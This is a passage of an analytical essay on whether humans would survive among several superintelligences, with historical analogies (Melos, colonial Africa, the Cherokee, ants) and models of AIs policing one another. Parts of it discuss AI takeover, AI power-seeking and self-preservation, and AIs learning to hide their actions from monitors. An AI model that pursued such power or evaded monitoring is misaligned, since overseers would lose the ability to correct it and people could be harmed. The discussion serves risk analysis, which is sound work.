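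The Melians therefore appealed to Athens' own interest. In Thucydides's account, they argue that Athens might lose its power one day and would then want others to listen to appeals for fairness. They also argue that attacking a neutral state would turn other neutrals into enemies, and that Sparta would help Melos because the Melians were Spartan colonists and Sparta's friends would stop trusting it if it didn't. The Athenians answer that they will risk losing their empire, that neutral states on the mainland don't worry them, and that Sparta won't cross a sea that Athens controls. They also think that sparing Melos would harm them, because their subjects assume that Athens leaves other states alone only out of fear.

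The Melians refused to submit, and Sparta didn't rescue them. When the city surrendered, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

The envoys described how states behave and never claimed that Melos deserved its fate. Their point about reputation is a problem for Assadi, who expects AIs to spare humans partly because robbing them would make other AIs nervous. At Melos, concern for reputation was a reason to attack. A superintelligence that left valuable land to humans might likewise look weak if superintelligences judged one another mainly by strength.

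### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gives the strong a reason for restraint, but it depends on the weak being dangerous. He argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. Since nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to give up the right to do whatever they like, as long as the others give it up too, because anyone who gave it up alone would be exposed to attack.

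In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes writes that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, but the reasoning also fits a superintelligence that rules alone. Several superintelligences of equal power would have Hobbes's reason to make peace, because each would be a danger to the others. They would have the same reason to include humans only if humans added to the danger, perhaps by helping one AI against another.

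A century later, in *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought kindness and compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to society, and a rule against robbing these creatures would be useless because robbing them would never cause us any trouble.

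Only our compassion would protect such creatures, and an unfriendly superintelligence has none for humans. Hume's examples suggest that compassion is unreliable even between people. He writes that Europeans felt so superior to Native Americans that they dropped "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also says that men in many countries reduced women to something like slavery and, acting together, were strong enough to keep them there. But women could usually win over individual men, break up the men's "confederacy" and gain a share of the rights. A friendly superintelligence might break up a coalition against humans in a similar way.

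David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality serves everyone's own interest. He treats moral rules as the result of a bargain in which each party compares its own concessions with everyone else's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractarianism*). Suppose a strong party can produce 90 units alone, a weak one 2, and the two together 100. Neither will accept less than it can produce alone, so the strong party can get at most 98 and the weak one at most 10, which is a possible gain of 8 for each. Gauthier's rule minimizes the largest concession, measured as a fraction of the conceding party's possible gain. Here each gives up half of its possible gain, so the strong party gets 94 and the weak one 6.

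If the two can produce only 92 together, they have nothing to bargain over. Gauthier's theory doesn't protect the weak party's 2 units either. He says that nobody may come to the bargain having improved their own position by worsening someone else's, but people accept that limit so that others will be willing to cooperate with them, and the strong party gains nothing by cooperating with this one. Gauthier writes that his theory gives a party no reason to refrain from coercing a much weaker one when it would gain most by doing so.

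Critics object that such a theory may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from justice altogether. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, replies that it is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier himself sometimes suggest, and that it can require decent treatment of many animals even if some beings have a higher moral standing than others. Someone with bargaining power could also insist on including the weak. A friendly superintelligence could do that for humans, but it might have to concede a lot in return. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Susan Dimock's warning that other parties may exploit any concern for others that people bring into the bargain.

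### Whether a more intelligent agent would be more moral

Many philosophers deny that moral reasons depend on power. They hold that torturing someone is wrong whether or not the victim can fight back. On this view, Gauthier has shown only that self-interest is a poor foundation for morality. A superintelligence would be better than people at discovering other kinds of truth, so perhaps it would also recognise moral truths and see that it should treat humans well.

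Moral truths would protect humans only if they exist, superintelligences discover them, the discovery changes what superintelligences do, and the truths favour humans. Even if each condition had a 60 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 13 percent.

Moral knowledge might not change what a superintelligence does. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the "orthogonality thesis". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could understand why people think murder is wrong, and use that understanding to predict what they will do, without changing its goal. The thesis could hold even if moral truths exist and a fully rational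 agent would act on them, because an AI might not have to be rational in that sense to outplan everyone else.

People can be intelligent without being decent. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, nearly all of them scored above average, several far above. We can't infer from this what happens far beyond the human range, but anyone who expects intelligence to bring decency there has to explain what would cause the change.

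Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and developers will build only some of them. AIs that learn from human writing may pick up concern for the weak. If they don't, the thesis implies that making them more intelligent won't necessarily give them that concern. An AI without it would probably not be harmless, since Bengio and colleagues argue that AIs are likely to seek power and self-preservation whatever goal they start with.

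Moral truth might also be bad for humans. Suppose that only total happiness matters, and the energy that supports one person could run a thousand happier digital minds. A superintelligence that acted on this might feel obliged to replace humans with those minds.

If intelligence reliably led to kindness, presumably every superintelligence would be friendly, and humans would be as safe under one ruler as among eleven. So this reply gives a different reason for hope than the friendly-minority argument, which is meant for a world where most superintelligences are unfriendly.

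### The meta-golden rule

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule" that might appeal even to a selfish agent. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had written it down.

Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits you because the people you treat well can treat you well in return. Under Good's rule, the reward has to come from someone else, and Vinge admits that the game-theoretic payoff is hard to describe.

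Suppose, as a simple case, that a superintelligence would give up a fraction *c* of everything it has by sparing humans. Let *p* be the chance that it will one day be at the mercy of a stronger agent, and *q* the amount by which sparing humans would raise the chance that the stronger agent spares it. If being spared is worth everything it has, sparing humans is in its interest when *pq* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a billionth, Greenblatt's upper estimate for the long run, and *p* is 1 percent, *q* only has to be above one in ten million. But if sparing humans meant pausing for a month while rivals doubled in size, *c* would be about a half, and *pq* would almost certainly be too small.

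It is also unclear whether *q* would be positive. The stronger agent would have to find out how the AI had treated humans and have a reason to reward good treatment. If the stronger agent took mercy as a sign of weakness, as the Athenians thought their subjects did, *q* could be negative.

A stronger agent might follow a rule of rewarding mercy to the weak because it feared someone stronger still. But an agent that knew it was the strongest would have nobody to fear, so it would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. The second-strongest could expect no reward from it and would have no such reason either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down. The rule can work only if no agent is sure of staying the strongest, which is more likely if several superintelligences keep overtaking one another than if one rules alone. Even then, they could protect themselves more directly by agreeing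 to spare any AI that fell behind, without including humans.

Superintelligences might also follow the rule when no one is watching. If they reason alike, one that decides to spare the weak has some evidence that a stronger one would make the same decision. Vinge hints at something like this when he writes that if people could follow the rule, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is in our universe. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of evidence is a reason to act. The evidence would also be weak if the stronger agent had very different goals.

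When Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC, the Athenians feared that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians, according to the historian Xenophon. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused because of what Athens had done for Greece in the wars against Persia. Sparta may also have wanted to keep Thebes from growing too strong. Neither reason had to do with how Athens had treated weaker cities.

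### The partition of Africa

In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa. Any power that took a new stretch of coast had to tell the others and keep enough authority there to protect trade and existing rights. The powers settled many later disputes by trading claims. In 1890, for example, Germany accepted British control of Zanzibar, and Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914, and no two western European powers had gone to war with each other over it.

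The Berlin agreement included a promise to protect African peoples and improve their lives. But in the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own property, his agents forced people to collect rubber, and millions probably died of violence, hunger and disease. Missionaries and campaigners in Britain and elsewhere publicised the abuses until Belgium took the territory from Leopold in 1908, which was 23 years after the promise. They had no share in governing the Congo and still brought about some improvement, so a friendly minority can achieve something by persuasion alone. But the campaign worked because enough people in Europe cared about what it revealed, and unfriendly superintelligences would not be moved by such evidence.

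Ethiopia kept its independence by fighting. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Rivalry among the Europeans helped him, because France and Russia were willing to arm an opponent of Italy. In 1935 Italy invaded again, this time with aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia belonged to the League of Nations, whose members had promised to defend one another, but the other members imposed only weak sanctions, and Italy conquered the country within a year.

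### Alliances and treaties with the strong

Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader, built a confederacy of Native American peoples that fought beside Britain against the United States in the War of 1812. At the peace talks, the British demanded a separate territory for their allies, then dropped the demand because the Americans wouldn't accept it. The treaty promised to restore the rights and possessions the allies had held in 1811, but Britain didn't enforce this. A superintelligence that cared about humans, but cared more about peace with its rivals, might make the same choice.

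The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico got more from their alliance with the Spanish. After helping Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521, they kept their own local government and much of their land for centuries under Spanish rule. The Spanish continued to need them as soldiers and as settlers on the northern frontier.

Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they defeated. Assadi thinks conquerors tend to take more when they are much more sophisticated than the people they conquer, and that the worst cases often involve military encounters between groups that share no legal system.

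Assadi's account of the Cherokee is more troubling. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without suffering. Many did, and the Cherokee also adopted a written constitution and won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832. But under Andrew Jackson's removal policy, the government forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps a quarter of them died. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the policy was bad for Americans too, because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse.

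If Assadi is right, the Americans had a selfish reason to keep their promises and broke them anyway. Superintelligences might judge their own interests better. But the Cherokee had property, treaties and a place in the stronger side's legal system, which are most of what Assadi hopes would protect humans. They still lost their land because nobody strong enough would enforce their rights.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. In the early nineteenth century, British colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in a short war and moved the survivors to a settlement on a smaller island, where most of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from others who had stayed elsewhere. The colonial government employed George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with the remaining groups, and he did so, although Assadi says that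 negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Robinson persuaded many to leave by making promises that the government then broke, and the Tasmanians had no way to enforce them.

The conquerors' aims may explain these cases better than each side's sophistication. The British in India wanted taxes and trade, which they couldn't have without Indians. The settlers in Tasmania and on Cherokee land wanted the land without the people. Being useful didn't make Indians safe, and at least five million died in the famine of 1876 to 1878 while India kept exporting grain. But the British had no reason to clear them from the country. A superintelligence that wanted the Earth's surface and had robots to do its work would be more like the settlers.

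### Small states among large ones

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined the roughly 200 states that existed at any time after 1816. About a third had lost their independence, about three quarters of those by force. Nearly all the violent cases came before the end of the Second World War. The record for weak peoples in general is worse, because the count leaves out many that other governments never recognised as states.

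Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to lose their independence. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, but fears that the other will take it first. Russia, Prussia and Austria dealt with this problem by dividing all of Poland among themselves in three stages, ending in 1795. Siam's survival between the British and French empires was therefore unusual. Rivalry between superintelligences could be just as dangerous for humans living on land that each fears another will seize.

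Conquest became much rarer after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against it, which the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. The United States acted partly out of self-interest, since it didn't want Iraq to control so much oil. Nuclear weapons have probably also helped, by making wars between great powers more dangerous. The norm didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, but many countries sent Ukraine weapons, and its own army stopped the attack on Kyiv.

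### What the survivors had

Ethiopia could defeat its attacker in 1896, and Kuwait had a protector that was able and willing to act. Melos was too weak to defeat its attacker, and Sparta didn't come to its aid. Among peoples who couldn't defend themselves, those whose work the conquerors wanted were more likely to survive and stay on their land than those who were merely in the way. Recognition by other governments has also helped, especially since 1945, because an attack on one recognised state weakens a rule that protects the others.

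When superintelligences arrive, humans will have recognised governments, useful skills and powerful armies. The skills and armies would probably be the first of these to stop protecting them. Recognition would then help only if the superintelligences still cared about respecting recognised governments, so humans would depend mainly on having a strong protector. A fully friendly superintelligence would be more committed to humans than Sparta was to Melos, but it would have to be strong enough to protect them and would have to act in time.

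The history may be too encouraging, because every strong power in it consisted of people, some of whom cared about the weak or at least found cruelty shameful. Superintelligences won't necessarily have either of these motives.

The norm against conquest is the best precedent for a rule among the strong that also protects the weak. But the great powers took it seriously only after learning from two world wars what conquest could lead to. If superintelligences had to learn the same way, humans might not survive the wars.

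## What human treatment of ants shows

The conquerors and the conquered in the last section were all human. A superintelligence might differ from people far more than Athens differed from Melos, so writers on AI often look at how people treat ants instead.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the ant comparison in 2015, when a teacher on Reddit asked him what to tell students about AI. He answered that the real risk is competence, not malice. You probably don't hate ants, he said, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area you plan to flood, "too bad for the ants" (Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He used the passage again in his last writings, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and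 SpaceX, makes a similar comparison in a 2018 documentary quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. He says an AI would destroy humanity without hard feelings if people happened to be in its way, much as road builders destroy an anthill.

Both remarks correctly point out that a weak party can die without anybody hating it. This can happen when a strong party wants the land where the weak party lives and gives no weight to the weak party's welfare. The point answers people who think an AI would have to turn evil before it could hurt anyone.

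Hawking's and Musk's remarks don't show how much harm to expect. Flooding a valley for a reservoir kills the ants there but leaves ants elsewhere alone. Whether most humans would survive, as most ants do, depends on how much of the Earth superintelligences would use. Hawking and Musk also imagine a project with one owner, but in a world of many superintelligences, others might object to the project.

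### How ants have fared

Ants have survived human indifference in enormous numbers. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all humans. There are 2.5 million ants for every person (Fayle and Klimes, 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*).

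People have still taken a great deal of habitat from ants. Humans have modified 55 percent of the world's ice-free land habitats, according to Fayle and Klimes, and ants are generally more abundant in forests than in the plantations that replace them. Schultheiss and colleagues found one-sixth as much ant activity in urban green spaces as in savannas, though many savannas are in the tropics, where ants are more common anyway. Earlier estimates of the total number of ants were little more than guesses, so nobody knows how many there would be without people. Some of the more than 15,700 named species and subspecies could also disappear without visibly changing the total of 20 quadrillion.

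People do sometimes set out to kill ants. In 1957 the United States government began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants, which sting people and livestock and had spread through the South. Aircraft dropped pesticides over millions of acres and killed birds and fish as well as ants, but the fire ants kept spreading. So ants survive partly because they are hard to exterminate. They are small, they live underground, and a single queen can start a new colony. Humans are large, easy to find and slow to reproduce, and a superintelligence that wanted to kill them would have better tools than people had against fire ants.

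### Moving a nest before building

In February 2020, two years after Musk's remark about the road, his company Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, to build a car factory. According to AFP's *Ants, bats and birds evicted for new German Tesla plant* (2020), Tesla had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and five bats, and German newspapers expected workers to dig out the ant colonies with shovels and small diggers. Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory* reports that the company also planned to put up 400 birdhouses and plant three times as many trees as it cut down.

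German law gives special protection to nearly all red wood ants, which build large mounds in forests, and a builder needs official permission to move a nest. In 2025 one nest delayed Neulichterfelde, a planned Berlin district of 2,500 homes, until the following spring. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) adds that the project was already five years late and had required moving 993 sand lizards before the ants were found.

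Both developers obeyed, whether or not they cared about ants, because the German state is stronger than they are and enough Germans had wanted the rule. A developer who waits for spring doesn't fall behind others in Germany, because the same rule binds them all. A friendly minority of superintelligences would want a similar arrangement, in which indifferent parties spare the weak because a rule applies to everybody and someone enforces it. But there would be no state above the superintelligences, so they would have to enforce the rule on one another.

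The rule also gives ants very little protection. It covers a few conspicuous kinds, which foresters value because they eat insects that damage trees. Most of Germany's more than 100 ant species have no special status. If the world's ants were spread evenly over its ice-free land, there would be about 1.5 million per hectare, or roughly 140 million on 92 hectares. A northern pine forest probably has fewer, but certainly many more than anyone planned to move. The factory still went ahead, so the best possible outcome for a wood ant at Grünheide was to survive somewhere else. The state environment office issued the permit in March 2022, according to MLUK's *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), a press release from Brandenburg's environment ministry.

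### What a minority has won for animals

Animals already live in a multipolar world of about 200 states and eight billion people. A minority of these people care a great deal about animals, and about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan. Yet animals are not doing well, which suggests that a small friendly minority is not enough to protect the weak.

In September 2022 the Swiss voted on whether to end factory farming. The proposal would have allowed up to 25 years to raise the minimum standard for farm animals to roughly that of organic farms, and would have applied the same standard to imports. About 63 percent voted against it, and Basel-Stadt was the only canton in favour. The 37 percent who supported it got nothing from the vote, although they were far more than one in ten.

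Less demanding proposals have done better. In 1978 more than 80 percent of Swiss voters approved an animal protection law that led to a ban on battery cages for hens. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12, which sets a minimum amount of space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. It also bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space, including those raised elsewhere. Most of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or stop selling to California, which has nearly an eighth of the country's population. Pork producers challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

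Most of the Californians who voted for Proposition 12 eat meat. They cared enough about pigs to pay somewhat more for bacon, but not enough to give it up. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that very slight care can matter when little is at stake. A few people who care a lot wrote the measure, collected signatures and campaigned for it, but it passed with the votes of many who care only slightly. Superintelligences might divide the work in the same way if many in the unfriendly majority cared a little about humans.

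Slight care can also leave many animals unprotected. Proposition 12 does nothing for chickens raised for meat, of which Americans kill more than nine billion a year. Worldwide, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and the average person eats about twice as much meat as in 1961. Advocates have won better conditions for some animals, but the total number in farms has kept growing because most people want something they can get only from the animals' bodies.

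Humans have protected wild animals most successfully where the majority gave up little. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Other oils had by then replaced whale oil, so most members lost almost nothing. Humpback whales have since recovered in much of their range. Norway, which still wanted to hunt, lodged an objection that exempted it from the decision.

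Our closest relatives show both outcomes. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that something similar could happen to us. Mountain gorillas, which live on steep, cold mountainsides, have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because tourists and foreign donors pay for their protection. Orangutans in Borneo also have devoted supporters, but their forest is valuable for timber and oil palm plantations. Researchers estimate that more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans disappeared between 1999 and 2015 because of hunting and forest loss. A friendly minority can do much more to protect a species with the same amount of money when nobody else wants the land.

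Hardly any of this helps ants. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and lobsters, but no insects. People's concern tends to weaken as animals become less like them, and humans may have less in common with a superintelligence than with an ant. That matters more if people rely on whatever sympathy AIs happen to develop than if developers successfully train an AI to care about humans, since that AI's concern wouldn't depend on resemblance.

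### Whether people would trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants, usually meaning that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything worth buying. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this is the wrong reason. Ellison and Gotelli (2021) observe that writers have long used ants as models for human societies but have thought much less about how people could interact with them. Grace works out what those interactions might look like.

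Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks and smoke inside walls, carry glue to cracks, and dig tunnels for cables or hoses. Farmers have used them to control other insects since about AD 400. We couldn't get most of this work by force, because killing the ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

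By Grace's estimates, ants could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for about $5 a day, which would buy less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time at $35 an hour. She puts an ant's diet at 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar, and she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day. The figures are rough, and cleaning floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

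According to Grace, we can't make deals with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI will be able to talk to us, so the main reason we don't trade with ants won't apply. She adds that the weaker party can trade without understanding everything the stronger one thinks. For example, being able to tell ants "Go over there and we won't kill you" would save many of them.

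Even with that simple offer, the weaker party might get very little. Suppose poisoning a nest in your kitchen would cost you $10, and the ants would move for $1 worth of honey. Paying them anything between $1 and $10 would leave you both better off. But if they believe you will otherwise poison them, they should leave for nothing. Being able to communicate would then save their lives but earn them no honey, and it would save them only if they had somewhere else to go.

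A more serious objection is that an AI could replace whatever humans offer. If someone invents a robot that cleans the cafeteria for $4 a day, the ants will lose the work however well they communicate. Comparative advantage wouldn't protect them, just as it didn't protect horses. Grace largely concedes this. She says ants can do many things that we can't, but AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and humans will then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Her only reply is that AIs may not reach that point as soon as they become very powerful, so humans might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

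The animals that people can communicate with are not an encouraging precedent either. A sheepdog understands commands and works for food, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. People bred wolves into dogs rather than negotiating with them for better service. Beekeepers take honey from their hives and leave sugar syrup in its place. Dogs and honeybees are numerous because they are useful and manageable. They fare better than animals living where people want to build a road, but they have little say in how they are treated. Unlike dogs, humans can understand a contract, but someone would still have to enforce it.

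### Where the comparison fails

Ants had no part in making people, and nobody selected human values for the benefit of ants. The few humans who care about ants do so more or less by accident. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to train their systems to do, and the systems learn from text full of human concerns. This gives humans a chance at friendly treatment that ants never had, but it doesn't guarantee it.

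People can also say what they need, whereas officials deciding how to move a wood ants' nest have to guess what the ants need. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about humans could ask them, and they could complain if it got the answer wrong.

In other respects ants are better placed than humans would be. They live under lawns and pavements and need hardly anything that people want. Their bodies contain 12 million tonnes of carbon worldwide, but nobody wants to harvest it. Humans occupy land and use water and electricity that superintelligences could put to other uses, so their position is more like that of orangutans in a valuable forest. People also benefit from ants without thinking about it. Schultheiss and colleagues mention that ants spread seeds and can dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year. An economy of machines might have no use for fertile soil, and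 so might not benefit from ants in this way.

Soares worries that an AI might kill humans to stop them from building a rival, but humans have no such reason to kill ants. People have also had powerful machines for only about 250 years and are still expanding the area they use, so the 20 quadrillion ants alive today don't show how many there would be after another thousand years of human expansion.

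### If ants had shaped human values

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and asks whether any version of this would have turned out well for the ants. He uses ants because a superintelligence will have options that no human can imagine. A human writer can't give examples of those, but he can give examples of human options that no ant could imagine.

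Conitzer assumes that the ants succeeded and that humans do what ants want, as ants themselves understand it. He doesn't ask whether the ants could have managed this technically. He presents the results in seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study the world, so when a disease kills whole colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second case, humans are free to plan, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some ants die each time, and nobody could explain to an ant what an anteater farm is.

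The next three memoirs add limits that would prevent such plans, and colonies collapse in all three. In the first of these, humans may study diseases in their free time but must keep to their old tasks. In the second, they may tell the ants what they have learned but do nothing else. In the third, they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from its nest but may not develop a drug against the fungus.

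In the sixth memoir, humans hold the ants' way of life sacred and may do anything to protect it except change it. They fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories for keeping ants on Earth safe. The ants are safe, but they can never spread into space, even if they might have liked to, because that would mean changing the anthill. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Its members disagree, but engineers act on the council's best guess and build spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light. The council's question may not have an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

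Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every possibility, and he acknowledges that the analogy is strained, since we created AI and ants didn't create us. The analogy also requires a superintelligence to be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. If people could understand its plans with enough time and help, they could still usefully take part in decisions. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident that people could understand everything important.

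A friendly superintelligence wouldn't necessarily repeat the first five failures. It could cure the disease whether or not anyone understood how. The outcomes in the last two memoirs are harder to avoid. The ants stay at the baseline forever in the sixth and may rise far above it in the seventh, but they don't decide anything that matters in either.

Having several friendly superintelligences could turn the council's disagreement into a bargaining problem. Suppose two of the eleven members are friendly, but one thinks humans would want Earth kept exactly as it is and the other thinks they would want to spread to other stars. Both are sincere, and humans may not understand the choice well enough to settle it. The nine unfriendly members could then offer a deal to whichever of the two asked for less.

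## Whether friendly superintelligences would keep their values and their share of power

A friendly superintelligence that struck a good bargain for humans, or built good defences for them, would have to uphold the bargain or maintain the defences for as long as humans lived. It could fail if it became too weak or stopped caring about humans.

### How giving could make a friendly AI weaker

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AIs that do little for people. Natural selection needs only a population whose members differ, pass on their traits, and spread faster or slower because of them. AIs could easily meet these conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so it will usually do better, and other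 companies will copy it. Even if some developers make altruistic AIs, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. This could happen quickly, because a generation of AIs might last minutes instead of decades.

An AI that gives resources to humans has less left to invest. Suppose a friendly AI and an unfriendly one start out equal and invest everything they keep, but the friendly one gives humans a tenth of what it earns. When the unfriendly AI has doubled in size ten times, the friendly one has doubled nine times and is half as large. When the unfriendly AI has doubled 100 times, the friendly one is about a thousandth as large.

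While people still choose which AIs to copy, they can favour the ones that treat humans well. Mohseni accepts a comparison with domestication, in which farmers breed animals for traits that would be useless in the wild. But in a multipolar world nobody would have that control over the superintelligences, so they would have to police one another.

### Penalties and the tipping point

Mohseni calculates how strict the policing would have to be. Friendly AIs leave humans a share *x* of their resources and keep 1 − *x*. Unfriendly AIs leave humans nothing, but monitors catch each one with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − *σq*. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, a few unfriendly AIs can spread through a friendly population whenever the expected penalty, *σq*, is less than *x*.

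Suppose *x* is 0.1, so friendly AIs keep 90 percent of what they own. If monitors catch half of the unfriendly AIs and take 40 percent of what those AIs own, the expected penalty is 0.2, and unfriendly AIs keep 80 percent on average. Because they keep less than the friendly AIs do, the unfriendly AIs die out.

This changes if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because unfriendly monitors don't catch anyone. When a fraction *z* of the population is unfriendly, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × (1 − *z*). At *z* = 0.3 it is 0.14, still enough to make the unfriendly AIs shrink. At *z* = 0.6 it is 0.08, so they keep 92 percent and grow. The tipping point is where the penalty equals the share that friendly AIs give away:

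*z* = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

Once unfriendly AIs make up more than half of the population, they take over.

If only one superintelligence in ten is friendly, the population is past this tipping point from the start. The few friendly monitors impose an expected penalty of 0.02, so the friendly AIs lose share unless they give humans less than 2 percent of their resources. They might do better if unfriendly AIs helped with the policing, but an AI that gives humans nothing has little reason to punish others for doing the same. It would need a payment, or a treaty it had other reasons to uphold.

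Penalties may also weaken as AIs learn to hide what they do. Mohseni simulated a population in which four fifths of the AIs initially cared very strongly about humans. During the simulation, the AIs became more capable and stopped needing humans, and the monitors' chance of catching an unfriendly AI fell by a factor of about 90. With a fixed mix of AIs, humans on average fell below the baseline three quarters of the way through. When AIs that kept more for themselves could spread, humans fell below it between 29 and 68 percent of the way through, depending on how fast those AIs spread.

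### When each AI leaves the giving to others

Suppose every superintelligence cares about humans at least a little. Each benefits when humans do well, no matter which AI helps them, so each would prefer that the others give the resources. Economists call something like this a public good. Mohseni shows that if each AI decides separately how much to give, an AI gives something only when every AI that cares more has already given all it can. The friendliest AIs therefore give all the resources, and they grow more slowly than the rest.

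For example, suppose a friendly AI and one that cares only slightly about humans each own half of everything, and each produces as much in a year as it owns. Humans need a tenth of all output. The friendly AI supplies that entire tenth, which takes a fifth of its own output in the first year and a larger fraction every year after that. After twelve years it owns only 7.5 percent of everything, so it couldn't meet humans' needs even if it gave away everything it produced.

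In Mohseni's general result, one AI can undo the others' gifts to humans if it owns anything at all and isn't friendly enough. An AI is friendly enough if it cares about humans more than a sole ruler would need to in order to choose to leave them at the baseline. If any AI with property falls short of that, humans' share eventually drops to what they need for the baseline, or lower. Mohseni presents this as an answer to the suggestion in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) that a single well-aligned AI might be enough to protect humanity.

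The result depends on the AIs deciding separately. People pay for public goods such as armies and street lights through taxes, which stop anyone from leaving the bill to others. Dai expects superintelligences to be able to make binding agreements, so they might do the same. An AI that cared slightly about humans might refuse to give alone but agree to give a hundredth of its income if all the others did. AIs that didn't care at all would join only if someone paid them. The problem also disappears if all the AIs care equally, because they can all give the same fraction and none falls behind.

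### Growing first and giving later

Supporting humans would barely handicap a friendly superintelligence if they needed only a tiny share of its resources. Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that a civilization that wants to create happiness across the stars can spread almost as fast as one that only wants to spread, because it can claim territory first and create the happiness afterwards. A friendly superintelligence could likewise invest nearly everything while growth was fast and do most of its giving later.

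Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", a more general version of this idea, is that whatever an unfriendly AI can do to gain influence, someone with similar resources and better values can do too, and gain about as much. If so, being friendly is hardly a disadvantage, because most ways of gaining power don't depend on what the power is for.

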